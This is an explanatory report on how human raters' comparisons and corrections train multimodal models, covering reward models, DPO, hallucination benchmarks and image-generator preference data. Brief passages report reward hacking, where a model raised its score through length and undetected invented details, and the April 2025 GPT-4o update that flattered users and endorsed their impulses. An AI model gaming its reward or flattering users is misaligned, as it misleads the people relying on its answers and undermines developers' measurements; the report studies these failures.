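# Human feedback on multimodal AI models: how raters correct and distort what models produce

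## What is a human feedback loop in a multimodal model?

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, video or sound. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts these models by their inputs and outputs. Some take in several kinds of data and answer only in text, some produce images, video or audio, and some do both in a single network. Developers train many of these models partly on people's judgements of their outputs. In this human feedback loop, the model produces something, people judge it, developers use the judgements to change the model, and people then judge the changed model's outputs.

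Most human feedback on multimodal models involves one of two cases. In the first, a user uploads a photograph and asks a question about it, and a vision-language model (a multimodal model that reads images or video and answers in text) replies. In the second, a user types "a fox asleep in a library, watercolour" and an image generator draws it. A rater, meaning anyone whose judgement of an output the developer records, can check whether the reply is true by comparing it with the photograph. The rater can also compare the watercolour with the prompt, but otherwise judges it mostly by taste.

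### One judgement on its way through the loop

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, were among the first to run such a loop on a vision-language model. Their system is old, but they published the exact instructions they gave their raters, so the steps are easy to follow. One of their examples is a photograph of a motorcycle parked at the side of a road with nobody on it. When LLaVA, the open model they started from, was asked the gender of the person riding the motorcycle, it answered that the rider was a woman.

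Researchers use the term hallucination for content in an answer that the image, video or sound does not support. An and colleagues trace such errors partly to models relying too much on language patterns. If a question presupposes a rider, the model is likely to describe one, whether or not the photograph shows one. Limited training data makes the problem worse. LLaVA's developers had trained it on about 150,000 synthetic conversations about images, at a time when datasets for text models contained more than 100 million examples.

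To gather feedback, Sun and colleagues took 10,000 conversations about images, had their model write alternative versions of the last answer, and showed crowdworkers the image, the conversation and two candidate answers. The crowdworkers chose the answer with fewer hallucinations or, if the two tied, the one that was more helpful or less incorrect. Judging which of two outputs is better is called a pairwise comparison. The set cost about 3,000 US dollars, or thirty cents a comparison.

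In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models with human feedback, Lambert gives the usual reason for asking people to compare answers instead of writing them, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than composing a good one. But the winner of a comparison is only better than its rival, and it may still be wrong. If "the rider is a woman" and "the rider is a man" are both false, a rater who has to choose between them will still pick a false statement. A correction, in which the rater marks the error and supplies the right content, avoids this problem but takes more work.

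Next the developer merges the judgements. If several raters judged each pair, the developer can take the majority vote or record every vote as its own comparison. Judgements on different criteria can also be merged. Sun and colleagues asked about honesty and helpfulness separately but trained a single reward model on the result. A reward model is trained on raters' judgements to predict how they would score a new output, and it can score millions of outputs that no person will see. The developer then trains the original model to produce outputs that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the original model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

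The changed model makes different mistakes from the old one, so the old comparisons gradually become less useful for correcting it. For text models, Lambert reports that comparisons of outputs from the current model, or a closely related one, work better than comparisons of other models' outputs, and cites Meta's Llama 2, whose developers collected preference data in 14 stages. Sun and colleagues were less sure that repeated collection was worth the money, because they thought fresh feedback was costly and not guaranteed to make a multimodal reward model much better at telling good answers from bad.

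Image generators learn from human feedback through much the same loop as text models. A generator typically offers several pictures for one prompt, and the user picks one to keep or enlarge. Lambert gives Midjourney, a commercial image generator, as an example of a service whose developers train on those picks. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), the technical report on a family of image and video generators, describes the next step, which is to train a reward model and then train the generator to get higher scores from it.

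### Feedback that leaves the model unchanged

Suppose the user replies, "Look again, nobody is on the motorcycle." A competent model will write a better answer because the complaint is now part of the text it works from. Its weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, don't change, so another user can upload the same photograph and get the same mistake. Asking an image generator to make the fox smaller likewise changes the next image but not the weights. These corrections are feedback on an answer, and they become feedback on the model only if the developer stores the exchange and later trains on it.

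A company can also change a model's behaviour for all users without changing its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The problem affected conversations in general, with or without images. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff first rewrote the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation, late on a Sunday night. This quickly softened the behaviour. The next day they began to restore the previous version of the model, including its weights, which took about 24 hours.

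Developers may train a model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or may only use them to compare two versions of a product. In either case, pressing the button does not change the model immediately.

### Who the raters are

Paid workers supply much of the data. Some are crowdworkers who take small online tasks, like those in the motorcycle project, and others work for specialist vendors. Lambert, writing about language models, says a small vendor contract costs around half a million dollars. The data arrive in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. He also says that, as of 2026, no open model had come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. Little is publicly known about who rates the leading models, or how much of the rating is now done by AI judges, which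 are models that rate other models' outputs in place of a person.

Experts are fewer and see less material, but they can notice things that nobody thought to ask about. Before the GPT-4o release, OpenAI's in-house testers simply talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. Users who tried the same version in a small trial liked it. OpenAI followed the users' preference and later called that the wrong decision.

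Ordinary users provide the largest volume of feedback, through thumb buttons, side-by-side choices and picks among generated pictures. They know what they wanted, which no hired rater does. They are also always judging answers to their own questions, which matters for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The GPT-4o update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, and OpenAI concluded that such data can favour agreeable answers. Lambert lists as an unsettled question, again for text, whether people should rate replies to their own prompts.

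### From comparisons to scores

A pile of comparisons contains no scores, only winners and losers. To get scores out of it, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one output. If output A has score $r_A$ and output B has score $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

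The right-hand form is the logistic function, written σ, applied to the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88% and a gap of 3 about 95%.

Only the differences between scores matter. Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling* that adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and no threshold on the scale separates true descriptions from false ones.

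The formula also shows that merging ratings hides why raters disagree. If seven out of ten raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 7/3, or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether all ten find the choice close or seven love watercolours and three hate them.

To build the reward model, Sun and colleagues started from a copy of their vision-language model and changed its last stage so that it put out a single number instead of words. They then adjusted it to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

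$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Here $r_w$ is the score of the answer that won the comparison and $r_l$ is the score of the one that lost. If the reward model scores the winner 1 point higher, the loss is about 0.31. If it scores the winner 1 point lower, the loss is about 1.31, so training corrects the reward model most strongly on pairs it ranks in the wrong order. For a vision-language model, the reward model receives the photograph as well as the question and the answer.

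### Training against the score, with a penalty for drifting

Training a model to get the highest possible score from a reward model goes wrong, because the reward model only imitates the raters and is fitted to a limited sample of outputs. The trained model can raise its score without improving what the score was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. Sun and colleagues ran into this in their first experiments. They had built their reward model from the same model whose descriptions needed fixing, and it sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the answers it scored. An invented detail could therefore go unpenalized or even earn a good score. To address this, they gave the reward model human-written captions of the image to check the answers against.

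The standard precaution is a penalty for moving away from the starting point. In words: maximise the average reward, minus a constant times the distance between the new model and the old one. In symbols, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\left(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(y|x)\right)$$

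The prompt, including any photograph, is $x$, and the output is $y$. The model in training is $\pi$, which assigns a probability to each possible output, and $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which training began. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Lambert's *Training Overview* explains that a large $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point, while a small one leaves it more freedom to increase its reward.

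Suppose a description earns a reward of 2, and the new model is ten times as likely to write it as the reference model was. The penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 10, which is about 2.3. If β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.23 and the net reward is 1.77. If β is 1, the penalty is 2.3 and the net reward is -0.3.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model producing the kinds of output that the reward model scores accurately, and it preserves variety, so that the model does not collapse into one high-scoring answer. An image generator would collapse in this way if it drew every prompt in the single style its raters liked best.

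Developers maximise the reward differently for text and pictures. A written answer is a string of separate words or word fragments, which can't be changed by tiny amounts, so developers use reinforcement learning. They sample answers, score them, and make the high-scoring ones more likely. They can do the same with image generators, but *Kandinsky 5.0* describes another method, which computes directly how small changes in the picture would alter the reward and adjusts the generator accordingly. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the dominant practice with both methods is to score only the finished picture.

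### DPO: the same objective without a reward model

The procedure so far is cumbersome because it needs a reward model, a reference model and a model in training, and it must sample and score new outputs throughout. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the penalised objective above has an exact solution on paper. The best possible model multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

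Their next move was to run that equation backwards. If the best model follows from the reward, the reward also follows from the best model: it equals β times the logarithm of $\pi(y|x)/\pi_{ref}(y|x)$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term is practically impossible to compute. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model at all:

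$$L_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred output and $y_l$ the rejected one. Each training step makes $y_w$ more likely and $y_l$ less likely, with larger adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could make a language model degenerate.

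*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the penalty for drifting remains in the comparison with the reference model. In the motorcycle example, suppose "nobody is riding it" is the preferred answer and "a woman" is the rejected one. For the gap in the loss to reach 1, which corresponds to the 73% seen earlier, the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one must rise from the reference model's odds by a factor of about 7 if β is 0.5, and by a factor of about 22,000 if β is 0.1. A high β therefore requires only a modest shift, so the model stays close to the reference model.

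Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on text models of up to 6 billion parameters, small by present standards, and found it at least as good as reinforcement learning on their tasks. Others have since adapted it to both running cases, and An and colleagues list versions that target hallucination in image descriptions and one for image generators. But DPO has not replaced reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks that in language-model practice, methods based on reinforcement learning still prevail despite their extra complexity, and that the leading models of 2026 go through many rounds of training that mix several methods.

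### Elo ratings

The Bradley–Terry formula can also rank whole models. Elo ratings, first devised for chess players, are scores computed from many pairwise comparisons. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison, so a gap of 1 in the Bradley–Terry formula corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The best-known ratings of models come from Arena, a company whose website lets visitors compare the outputs of two unnamed models and vote. Arena's *FAQ* describes the calculation as a Bradley–Terry fit to all the votes, similar to Elo. Only votes cast before the models' names appear count towards the ranking.

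A small lead in Arena's text-to-image ranking means little. In the art category on 29 November, which drew on 953,510 votes for 88 models, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst was first with 1,422 points and GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst was second with 1,418 (Arena, 2026). A four-point lead corresponds to winning 50.6% of direct comparisons. The leader should win about 72% against the fifteenth-place model, which had 1,258 points. Developers cite point gains as measures of progress. For example, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) announced a 79-point improvement over the company's previous image model, which corresponds to winning roughly 61% of comparisons.

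Leaderboard votes can shape models even if nobody trains on the votes. Arena lets companies enter unreleased versions of a model under code names, so a company can enter several and release the one voters prefer.

### What images, video and sound add to the rater's job

To judge a description, the rater must check each claim against the picture, and sometimes against facts outside it. Sun and colleagues give another example, a photograph with the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas". Their reference answer infers that the place is an airport in Houston. The model trained on human feedback gave a longer answer that named George Bush Intercontinental Airport and said a large sign gave the airport's name. Sun and colleagues present this as the more helpful answer. But Houston has two passenger airports, and the slogan they quote doesn't include the name of either. A rater who doesn't know about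 the second airport, or doesn't go back to read the sign, will reward the extra detail.

Video takes longer to rate because a fault may last half a second and the rater has to watch the whole clip to find it. An and colleagues list what raters and reward models have to weigh in video: whether the subject stays the same from frame to frame, whether the motion looks natural and physically plausible, and whether the clip matches the prompt. For speech, the list includes intelligibility, naturalness and likeness to a particular speaker.

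Generated pictures raise a different difficulty because there is no right answer to check them against. NVIDIA gives this reason for offering developers a voting tool for captions and generated video, and it recommends an automatic score where a correct answer and a way to measure it exist. A vote between two pictures of a fox also combines several judgements. The rater may have preferred the brushwork in one, or noticed that the other had no library in it, but the data record only which picture won.

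## How do human corrections reduce false descriptions of images?

Sun and colleagues trained a model, LLaVA-RLHF, on their 10,000 human comparisons and asked it again about the parked motorcycle. It wrote that the image showed only a motorcycle at the side of the road, then added that the rider could be a man or a woman. The feedback had stopped the false claim about the rider's gender, but the answer still assumed there was a rider.

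The raters' instructions in this 2023 project put truth before helpfulness, but when Sun and colleagues first trained the model on the comparisons in the ordinary way, it became better at conversation and no more truthful. The 7-billion-parameter version rose from 86.3 to 93.4 on LLaVA-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades answers for general quality. It stayed at 1.8 on MMHal-Bench, a test of 96 image questions that Sun and colleagues wrote to provoke hallucinations.

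The fault lay in the reward model. Besides missing some invented details, it gave longer answers higher scores, so the model learned to write at length. Sun and colleagues made three repairs:

- They showed the reward model captions, usually five per image, from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs that people have captioned and labelled. For some multiple-choice questions they showed it written explanations of the right answer instead.
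- They deducted points for wrong answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions, where the right answer was already on record.
- They deducted points for length, because longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations.

With these repairs, the MMHal-Bench score rose to 2.1 and the LLaVA-Bench score rose slightly to 94.1. The gain in truthfulness is modest, and Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench. They also tested the repairs together in their main comparison, so it is unclear how much the captions contributed. Raters can't use captions to detect every invented detail. If five captions mention a motorcycle and a road but no rider, an invented rider is easy to spot, but an invented scratch on the fuel tank is not, because few people would mention a real scratch in a caption.

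### Rewriting only the false words

A comparison also doesn't show where the losing answer went wrong. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked raters to find the false segments in an answer and rewrite only those. The rewritten answer then became the preferred one and the original the rejected one.

To explain why this should work better, Yu and colleagues split the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer into three parts:

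$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the true preference, such as a correct colour in place of a wrong one. $Y_s$ is shallow bias, features that happen to accompany the preferred answers in the data but did not affect the raters' judgement. $Y_n$ is noise, the many ways of wording the same thing.

Suppose a photo shows a black motorcycle. One answer reads "A red motorcycle is parked by the road" and the other reads "In this charming scene, a black motorcycle waits at the roadside". The rater picks the second because its color is correct. But the second answer also contains "charming", and if that word appears in many winning answers, the model may learn to use it more often. The difference between "by the road" and "at the roadside" is noise, which doesn't mislead the model but increases the number of examples it needs to learn the pattern that matters. If the rater instead changes "red" to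 "black" in the first answer and leaves the rest alone, the two versions differ only in the color, so the comparison reflects almost nothing except the rater's true preference.

Corrections don't remove every shallow pattern, though. If raters cut invented objects more often than they add missing ones, the preferred answers will name fewer objects, and the model may learn to name fewer too.

Yu and colleagues collected corrections to answers that Muffin, the open vision-language model they wanted to improve, gave to 1,400 prompts. The corrected answers averaged 64 words, with between two and three corrected segments each. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20% and numbers for 17%. Most of the rest concerned actions or attributes such as colour.

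### Giving the corrected words more weight

Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, meaning its words or word fragments, and counts each token equally. In a 64-word answer with one wrong colour, the word that matters is easily swamped. Yu and colleagues therefore replaced the sum with a weighted average, which they call dense DPO:

$$\log \pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i|x,y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i|x,y_{<i})\right]$$

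Here $y_u$ is the set of unchanged tokens and $y_c$ the set of corrected ones. The term $p(y_i|x,y_{<i})$ is the probability of a token given the image, the prompt and the tokens before it. The weight γ is greater than 1, and Yu and colleagues set it to 5. The divisor $N$ equals the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected tokens, and it prevents answers from scoring higher just because they are longer. The rest of the DPO loss stays the same.

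If "red" is corrected to "black" in "A red motorcycle is parked by the road" and each word counts as one token, the sentence has seven unchanged words with a weight of 1 each and one corrected word with a weight of 5, so $N$ is 7 + 5 = 12. The corrected word has 5/12 of the total weight, or 42%, compared with one eighth if all words were weighted equally.

Suppose that training doubles the probability of "black" and halves the probability of "red", compared with the reference model. Each change widens the gap between the two answers by the natural logarithm of 2, for a total of about 1.39. The opening "A" makes no difference because it comes before the correction and is equally likely in both versions. The six later words follow a different colour in each version, so their probabilities can shift a little. If these shifts add another 0.7, the correction supplies two thirds of the gap in ordinary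 DPO. Dense DPO multiplies the correction's contribution by five, to about 6.93, which raises its share to 91%. Training then depends much more on the colour and less on incidental changes in the rest of the sentence.

### Three measures of the same improvement

The trained model, also called RLHF-V, made fewer errors than Muffin on every measure, but the size of the improvement varied widely. When human raters evaluated the answers, the share with a false object fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, a relative reduction of 34.8%, which is the paper's headline figure. The share with a false statement of any kind fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative reduction of 26%. On Object HalBench, an automatic test, the share of descriptions with a false object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%, a relative reduction of 76%.

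Part of the explanation is that the tests count different errors. For Object HalBench, Yu and colleagues had models describe 300 COCO photographs in detail, used ChatGPT to list the objects in each description, and checked the lists against COCO's labels. The test therefore covers only the common kinds of object that COCO labels, and errors in colour, number or position don't affect the score. In the human evaluation, raters read 146 answers and marked false segments of every kind. Two thirds of the questions came from MMHal-Bench and had been chosen for that benchmark because an earlier model got them wrong.

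The other part is that an answer counts as hallucinated if it contains even one error. If each answer contains three errors and training removes each error independently with a probability of one half, about half the errors disappear but only about one answer in eight becomes error-free. The share of answers containing a false statement of any kind can therefore stay high even when the model makes many fewer errors. That share is also the measure closest to what a user cares about, and for RLHF-V it was still more than half.

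A model can also improve its score by saying less. On Object HalBench, where lower scores are better, RLHF-V scored 12.2% and GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision-language model, scored 13.6%. But GPT-4V mentioned about twice as many objects per answer, so it had about twice as many chances to be wrong. GPT-4V did better in the human evaluation, which covered all kinds of error, with false statements in 45.9% of its answers.

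Yu and colleagues also looked at whether models invent objects because a scene usually contains them, such as a person in a street. They took ten common objects for each of four kinds of scene and compared how often models invented them in general with how often they did so in the matching scene. The average rate rose from 21.8% to 31.0% for LLaVA-1.5, another open model of the time, and from 3.9% to 5.6% for RLHF-V. Yu and colleagues emphasise RLHF-V's smaller rise in percentage points and conclude that the corrections taught it the limits of reasonable guessing. RLHF-V did invent far fewer objects overall, but in proportion both models' rates rose by a little over 40%.

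### How much the corrections did

Besides training Muffin on the corrections, Yu and colleagues tuned it on VQAv2, a large set of short questions about images with answers written by people, and stopped cropping the training images at random. Random cropping is a common way to add variety, but it can remove an object that the accompanying text still mentions, which trains the model to describe things that aren't there. To separate the effects of these changes, they trained versions of the model with one part missing or altered and ran the human evaluation on each.

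| Version | Answers with a false object | Answers with any false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6% | 74.7% |
| VQAv2 tuning, no corrections | 34.3% | 65.1% |
| VQAv2 tuning and corrections, ordinary DPO | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| VQAv2 tuning and corrections, dense DPO (RLHF-V) | 21.9% | 55.5% |
| RLHF-V with random cropping | 18.5% | 59.6% |

Tuning on VQAv2 accounted for half of the fall in answers with any false statement but did not reduce false objects. The corrections brought all of the improvement on objects and most of the remaining fall in answers with any false statement. Dense DPO added little, since the difference between 57.5% and 55.5% is three answers out of 146. Ordinary DPO produced fewer wrong numbers, though more wrong positions. The evidence for the corrections is therefore fairly good, but Dense DPO's weighting, though sensible, has thin support. Random cropping reduced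 false objects but increased the number of answers containing some error.

Yu and colleagues say the model gained this accuracy without becoming less helpful, which is mostly fair. Its LLaVA-Bench score for conversation rose from 89.3 to 93.1, but its scores fell from 79.7 to 75.3 for detailed description and from 97.7 to 91.6 for complex reasoning. The test has only 30 questions of each kind, so these falls may be due to chance, though one would also expect them if the model had become more cautious.

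### MM-RLHF: more feedback, on more than truth

By 2025 some researchers wanted human feedback to improve vision-language models in general, with reducing hallucination as one goal among several. The largest such effort in this report is *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The team started with 10 million questions and instructions about images and video, grouped them by image similarity, and sampled about 30,000 so that no kind of image dominated. Several strong models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered each question. Over two months, more than 50 raters scored the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, ranked them, and wrote down their reasons. The rankings yielded 120,000 comparisons.

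In this design, raters used corrections only to break ties. When all the answers to a question were equally poor, the rater wrote a correct one so that the model would have something good to learn from. When all were equally good, the rater deliberately added an error to make a rejected version.

Zhang and colleagues used the written reasons to train a reward model that critiques an answer before scoring it. Raters' notes were accurate but terse, so GPT-4o expanded them before training. On a test that required the reward model to rank every pair of answers to a question correctly, a version trained on comparisons alone succeeded about half the time. Training on the raters' own notes added 5 points, and training on the expanded notes added 17. Given a human critique when scoring, the reward model succeeded about 90% of the time. This fits what Sun and colleagues found with captions. Reward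 models can score an answer reasonably well once someone has pointed out its error, but they often fail to detect the error from the picture themselves.

The final step was a variant of DPO in which the constant β depends on how far apart the reward model places the two answers:

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\left(1 + w\left(1 - e^{-k\delta}\right)\right)$$

The margin δ is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, and $w$ and $k$ control how much and how quickly β rises as the margin grows. Zhang and colleagues started from a $\beta_0$ of 0.1. If $w$ and $k$ were both 0.5, β would stay at 0.1 for a pair with a margin of 0, rise to about 0.13 for a pair with a margin of 2, and never exceed 0.15. The aim is for the model to learn more from pairs where the reward model is confident.

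Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, also raise β for pairs with an obvious winner, but for nearly the opposite reason. They want to limit what the model learns from these easy pairs, because they found that models trained with ordinary DPO overfit them, learn too little from the subtle ones and lose some general ability. Both reasons are consistent with the formula, since a higher β makes the first updates on a pair larger but also makes them fade sooner once the model ranks the pair correctly. Whether the change reduces hallucination probably depends on which effect dominates over a full training run.

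The results for MM-RLHF were uneven. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the largest model that Zhang and colleagues trained, the average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 40.2% to 13.9%. The model's win rate in WildVision, a test of open-ended conversation, rose from 15.2% to 37.2%. Hallucination barely moved:

| Test of LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | 38.5% | 38.5% |
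| Object HalBench, descriptions with a false object | 44.0% | 41.7% |
| Object HalBench, object mentions that are false | 8.5% | 7.7% |

The model's overall MMHal-Bench score rose from 3.22 to 4.08, even though its hallucination rate stayed the same. The score also depends on how informative an answer is, so the true answers had probably become more informative.

The 120,000 comparisons therefore reduced false objects less than the 1,400 corrections had in 2023. The two projects started from different models, and Muffin had more room to improve, so the results don't cleanly compare corrections with rankings. Two differences in the data probably mattered too. All 1,400 corrections concerned false statements, whereas MM-RLHF's raters also judged helpfulness and ethics. Yu and colleagues also corrected their own model's answers, while Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model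 on answers from much larger ones.

### Why the answers should come from the model in training

Training a weaker model on a stronger model's better answers can make it hallucinate more. Yu and colleagues tuned RLHF-V on 1,200 detailed image descriptions from GPT-4V. The model began to mention far more objects, and the share of its answers that included an object that wasn't in the image rose from 21.9% to 45.2%. It had learned to imitate GPT-4V's descriptions but couldn't recognize everything in the images that GPT-4V could.

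Human writers can cause the same problem. Sun and colleagues point out that the people who write training answers don't know what the model can make out in a picture. A rater who corrects the time on a small, blurred clock may therefore be training the model to guess at clocks. Correcting the model's own answer reduces this risk because the rater keeps most of its words, but the corrections may still include details the model can't make out.

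Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, make this objection to corrections in general, and their method uses no corrections or other human labels. The model being trained describes a photograph several times, and an image generator draws a new picture from each description. A second model, acting as judge, compares the new pictures with the original and lists the objects that keep recurring, assuming that these are really in the photograph. The model being trained then writes eight descriptions with the list as a hint, and the judge picks the best and the worst to form a pair for DPO.

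On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this reduced the share of descriptions that mentioned an object that wasn't in the image from 51.3% to 4.0% on Object HalBench. The benefit was smaller when other models wrote the descriptions used in training. Averaged over several hallucination measures, the error rate was 25.2% before training. It fell to 3.7% when the model trained on its own descriptions, 11.2% with those of the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 15.6% with those of GPT-5 mini.

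The largest error reductions were for LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that researchers still use to compare methods. On four newer models, the same procedure reduced the average error rate by 12% to 25%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate fell from 9.5% to 8.2%. A method that removes most of an old model's errors may therefore do little for a current one.

### Corrections without people

Qiu and colleagues trained on 180,000 machine-made pairs instead of using human raters, for the usual reason that manual annotation is laborious and hard to scale. The raters for MM-RLHF, for example, needed more than eight minutes on average for each of the 9,575 image questions that called for a long answer, so a single pass took more than 1,270 hours.

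Many newer methods apply the logic of human correction without human raters. In *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026), two vision-language models check each object, attribute and relation in an answer. If both independently judge one false, the system looks for a replacement and rewrites the answer. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) describes the reverse procedure. The model keeps its original answer as the preferred one and adds errors to a copy by describing objects that often appear in such scenes, without using the picture. The original may also contain errors, but the copy contains more. For video, *Decoupling Perception from Reasoning for Hallucination-Resistant Video Understanding* (2025) describes pairs of captions that match in style and length but differ in a planted error, such as two events in the wrong order. RLHF-V's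 corrections follow the same principle that the two answers should differ only in factual accuracy. Other methods, such as RLAIF-V, use a model's judgements in place of a rater's.

In open research, large-scale training against hallucination now relies mostly on machine-made preference pairs. Yu and colleagues expected this in 2023, writing that they would try collecting preferences from models once models became trustworthy enough. Companies with the strongest models may still pay for human corrections, but they disclose little about their raters.

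### How often current models hallucinate

Recent models make far fewer false statements about images than those of 2023, but they still make them regularly. For *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2025), people checked about 104,000 sentences, most of them from image descriptions by ten models. They judged 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences false, compared with 7.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.2% for GPT-4o and 26.6% for ShareGPT, an older captioning model. GPT-5 wrote about 4.5 sentences per image, so it made roughly one false statement in every three or four descriptions. ShareGPT averaged more than two false sentences per description. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both have successors, which may do better.

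How often models describe images falsely depends heavily on the task. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) gave five open models questions about misleading or unusual pictures, such as a cat with three legs. Three raters checked each answer, and most of their annotations of randomly chosen answers marked nothing false. Chest X-rays are much harder. *HalluCXR* (2026) reports that an automatic keyword check flagged hallucinations in about 71% of readings by both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. That figure may be imprecise because a keyword check is cruder than a human reader, but any rate near it would be too high for hospital use.

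The errors that remain are also harder to find. Saito and colleagues asked models to score sentences for accuracy and measured how often a true sentence scored higher than a false one, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 scored the true sentence higher 85% of the time for ShareGPT's sentences, but only 70% for its own. A model can't correct an error it doesn't detect, so this is a problem for machine-made corrections, especially with the strongest models, which have no better model to check them.

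Human checking is difficult too. In one example from Mickus and colleagues, a model was asked what a black sheep was doing and answered that it was grazing. All three raters marked invented content in the answer, but one marked four short pieces, another marked two longer stretches, and the third marked the whole answer. A method like dense DPO, which gives extra weight to whatever the rater changed, would train the model differently depending on which rater it relied on.

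People now do much of this work to build tests. *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark* (2025) used annotators' corrections of wrong answers to questions about several images to test whether reward models prefer the corrected version. Mickus and colleagues asked people to write false answers on purpose. A collection of one model's mistakes goes out of date when a new model makes different ones, but human writers can supply whatever kind of error a test needs. Raters agreed with each other more about these invented errors than about the models' real ones.

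## How do people's choices train image and video generators?

Raters can replace a false word in a description, but few could repaint a badly drawn paw, so people give image generators feedback mostly by choosing between finished pictures. The method for training a generator on those choices depends on how it produces images.

### How a generator draws

Most current image and video generators use diffusion or a closely related method, flow matching. Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to pictures and having a network learn to remove it. Generating a new picture may take 40 steps. The network starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the prompt.

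Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, describe flow matching as the dominant choice in recent systems because it needs far fewer steps for the same quality. It mixes picture and noise along a straight line:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

Here $x_0$ is the picture, $x_1$ is the noise, and $t$ is the share of noise, from 0 to 1. The network takes the mixture as input and learns to predict the direction $x_1 - x_0$. To generate a picture, it starts from noise and moves in the opposite direction. These steps add no randomness, so the same prompt and starting noise always give the same picture.

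Generating pictures this way makes human choices harder to use for training. People judge only the finished picture, although the model took dozens of steps to produce it. Reinforcement learning and DPO, as developers use them for text, also need the probability of the model's whole output. A language model gives that probability for every answer it writes, but there is no practical way to compute it for a picture from a diffusion model.

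### Who chose, and what the instructions asked

Companies that run image generators see large numbers of people's choices among images but seldom publish them. In 2023, three research teams built open collections of such choices, and a much larger successor to one of them followed in 2025.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, put an image generator on the web and recorded users' choices. A user wrote a prompt, saw two pictures, and clicked the better one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected picture with a new one. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, quote the instruction, which named no criteria: "Click the image you personally prefer." Users were judging pictures they had wanted for themselves, and outsiders found their choices hard to guess. Friends and colleagues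 of the *Pick-a-Pic* researchers scored 68.0% when they tried, on a measure where random guessing scores 56.8%.

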